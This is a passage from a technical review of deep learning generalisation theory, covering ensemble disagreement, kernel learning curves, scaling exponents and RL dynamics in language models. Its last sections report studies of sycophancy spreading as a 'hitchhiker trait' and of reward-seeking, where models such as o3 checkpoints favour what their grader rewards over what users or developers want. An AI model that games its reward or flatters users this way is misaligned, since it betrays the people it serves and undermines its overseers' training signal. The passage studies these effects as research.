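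The multi-view theory suggests why real networks come close to meeting the calibration condition. Suppose that half of a class's single-view images show one feature and half show the other. If random initialisation makes networks equally likely to learn either feature, half of the networks classify each image correctly. Assuming that the rest all choose the same wrong label, each image gives one correct and one incorrect image-label pair with $q=0.5$, so half of these pairs are correct, as calibration requires. If 74% of networks learn the same feature, which is about the most that the measured disagreement allows, the networks are too confident, because labels chosen by 74% of them are correct only half the time.

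The model of common and rare features by Jiang, Baek and Kolter offers another explanation for why the disagreement between two networks roughly matches their error. Two networks usually recognise an image with common features, so they agree and are right. On images with only rare features, both usually guess, and two independent guesses differ exactly as often as one guess is wrong. If each network fails to recognise an image with probability $p$, the disagreement is $2-p$ times the error. In the settings described earlier, this ratio is 1.16 for rare images and 1.92 for common ones. The model therefore accounts for a rough match, but it predicts disagreement above the error, whereas measured disagreement was equal to the error or slightly below it. Real networks that lack the right feature must therefore often make the same mistake.

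Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem may have little practical use. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a reliable estimate is most needed. Checking calibration on a new data set also requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

A distribution shift can break the calibration altogether. If every new image lacks the feature that 74% of networks learned, the error rises to 74%, but the disagreement stays at 38%. In MNIST-CIFAR, networks that all rely on the digit would agree on every image after the digits were swapped, and all be wrong. Ensembles help under a shift, and disagreement can be a sign of one, because the networks have learned different features.

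### Formulas for test error

For models with fixed features, theorists can calculate the test error before training. A kernel splits the possible functions into independent components, the eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Let $v_i$ be the target's coefficient on component $i$, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, and $\delta$ the ridge penalty. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average error after training on $n$ examples. In a common form, it is

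$$\text{error}=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big),\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

$L_i$ is the fraction of component $i$ that the model learns, between 0 and 1. The constant $\kappa$ is set so that $\sum_i L_i+\delta/\kappa=n$. Without a penalty ($\delta=0$), the fractions therefore add up to the number of examples, $n$. The model learns larger fractions of the components with larger eigenvalues.

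As an example, take 10 components with eigenvalue 1, 1,000 components with eigenvalue 0.01, no noise, no penalty and 100 training examples. The requirement gives $\kappa=0.1$, so the model learns 91% of each strong component and 9% of each weak one. The factor in front is 1.2. For a target with variance 1, the test error depends on where the target lies:

| Target made up of | Training error | Test error |
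|---|---|---|
| Strong components | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weak components | 0 | 0.99 |

The same model fits both training sets perfectly, but it predicts almost perfectly in one case and hardly better than a constant guess in the other. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found this kind of difference between true and random labels, and here a formula gives its size in advance. To use the formula, the researcher has to know the target's coefficients, which come from labelled data. The formula also assumes that the kernel doesn't depend on the training labels. In the rich regime the kernel does depend on them, so using a trained network's kernel in the formula explains the network's accuracy after the fact rather than predicting it.

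A theory of how feature learning changes the error can still start from the initial kernel. With unlimited data, a lazy network trained for time $t$ has learned the components with eigenvalues above about $1/t$, and its remaining loss often follows a power law, $t^{-\beta}$. A target with $\beta<1$ is hard in the sense that an exact fit with the initial features would need infinitely large weights. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found in a solvable model that feature learning raises the exponent for such targets to

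$$\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

For easier targets the exponent stays the same. A rough argument explains the change for hard targets. In a two-layer network, larger weights speed up learning, and for a hard target the weights keep growing as the network learns finer components. Suppose that by time $t$ the network has progressed as far as a lazy one would by time $T$. The weights that combine the initial features then have a length of about $T^{(1-\beta)/2}$, which speeds up progress by the same factor, so $dT/dt=T^{(1-\beta)/2}$. Solving this gives $T\approx t^{2/(1+\beta)}$, so the loss $T^{-\beta}$ falls as about $t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}$.

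| $\beta$ | Exponent, lazy | Exponent, with feature learning | Extra training for a tenfold lower loss, lazy | The same, with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 10,000 times | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 100 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

Experiments with networks that fit functions on a circle, and with convolutional networks on images, supported the distinction between hard and easy targets. The distinction is a prediction because $\beta$ depends only on the initial kernel and the target. But it concerns training time, and a network with limited data can stop improving long before the power law ends. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents for language models from their training text. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

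### Rank as a signal

The rank of a network's weights is easier to compute than any of these quantities, but it is less informative. Yunis found lower ranks in the middle layers of networks trained on true labels than in those of networks trained on random ones. Rank therefore distinguishes two networks that both fit their training data perfectly but have very different test errors. But that comparison is between extremes and gives no threshold below which a network generalises. A low rank can also mean that the network has lost a useful feature, as in the cat and dog example with weight decay.

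In large language models, low rank has been more useful for predicting the course of training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that keeping only the strongest singular component of the weight change during reinforcement learning recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component also moved along a nearly straight line, so its early movement predicted where it would end. Extrapolating from a short initial stretch made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A later version of the paper extends the tests from 8 models to 13.

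This forecast was made from early checkpoints and compared with later ones. It predicts performance on the kind of task that the reward measures, but not what else the model learns.

### Traits that spread in reinforcement learning

A model can earn rewards for the wrong reasons, just as a classifier can rely on a spurious feature. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that received a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

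Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such habits spread. They define a trait by a score $s(x,a)$ for each prompt $x$ and answer $a$, for example 1 if the answer agrees with a suggestion from the user and 0 if it does not. Let $\omega(x,a)$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old model is 1, so the average trait score changes by

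$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 40% of answers agree with the user, and a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.1 on average. The trait's level rises to 44%, so the covariance is 0.04. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend directly on agreement, as long as agreeing answers happen to be correct more often. Soubki and colleagues call agreement a hitchhiker trait in that case.

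Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct in 10% to 90% of the training problems, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned a reward. They measured how strongly a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers towards it. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the covariances closely followed the measured change in this pull.

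This agreement is expected because the equation is an identity. For a trait that depends only on the text, it can fail only through sampling error. It also requires the model's probabilities after the step, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. A forecast requires a rule for $\omega$. If each answer's probability changed in proportion to how far its reward $r$ exceeded the average, the covariance would become $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$, which a researcher could measure before the step. Real updates don't follow this rule because answers share weights, so rewarding one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

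They also tracked features inside a model, but trained only the layers above the one they measured. This kept each feature's definition fixed, and it means the changes they saw came from the model writing different text, not from new features in that layer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) uses a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computation over more kinds of task should favour strategies that work in all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

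In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, a model can succeed at each task either by reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or by using a skill specific to that task, and practice can make both perfect. With a single task, reward-seeking takes over only if it works better at the start or improves faster. With many tasks, practice in one also strengthens reward-seeking in the others, while task-specific skills may carry over less. Reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as there are enough tasks. This result depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* presents the effect of task variety as a hypothesis and proposes experiments in which researchers would control these quantities.

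The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both studies compared different amounts of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety. That would require runs with the same amount of computation but different numbers of tasks.
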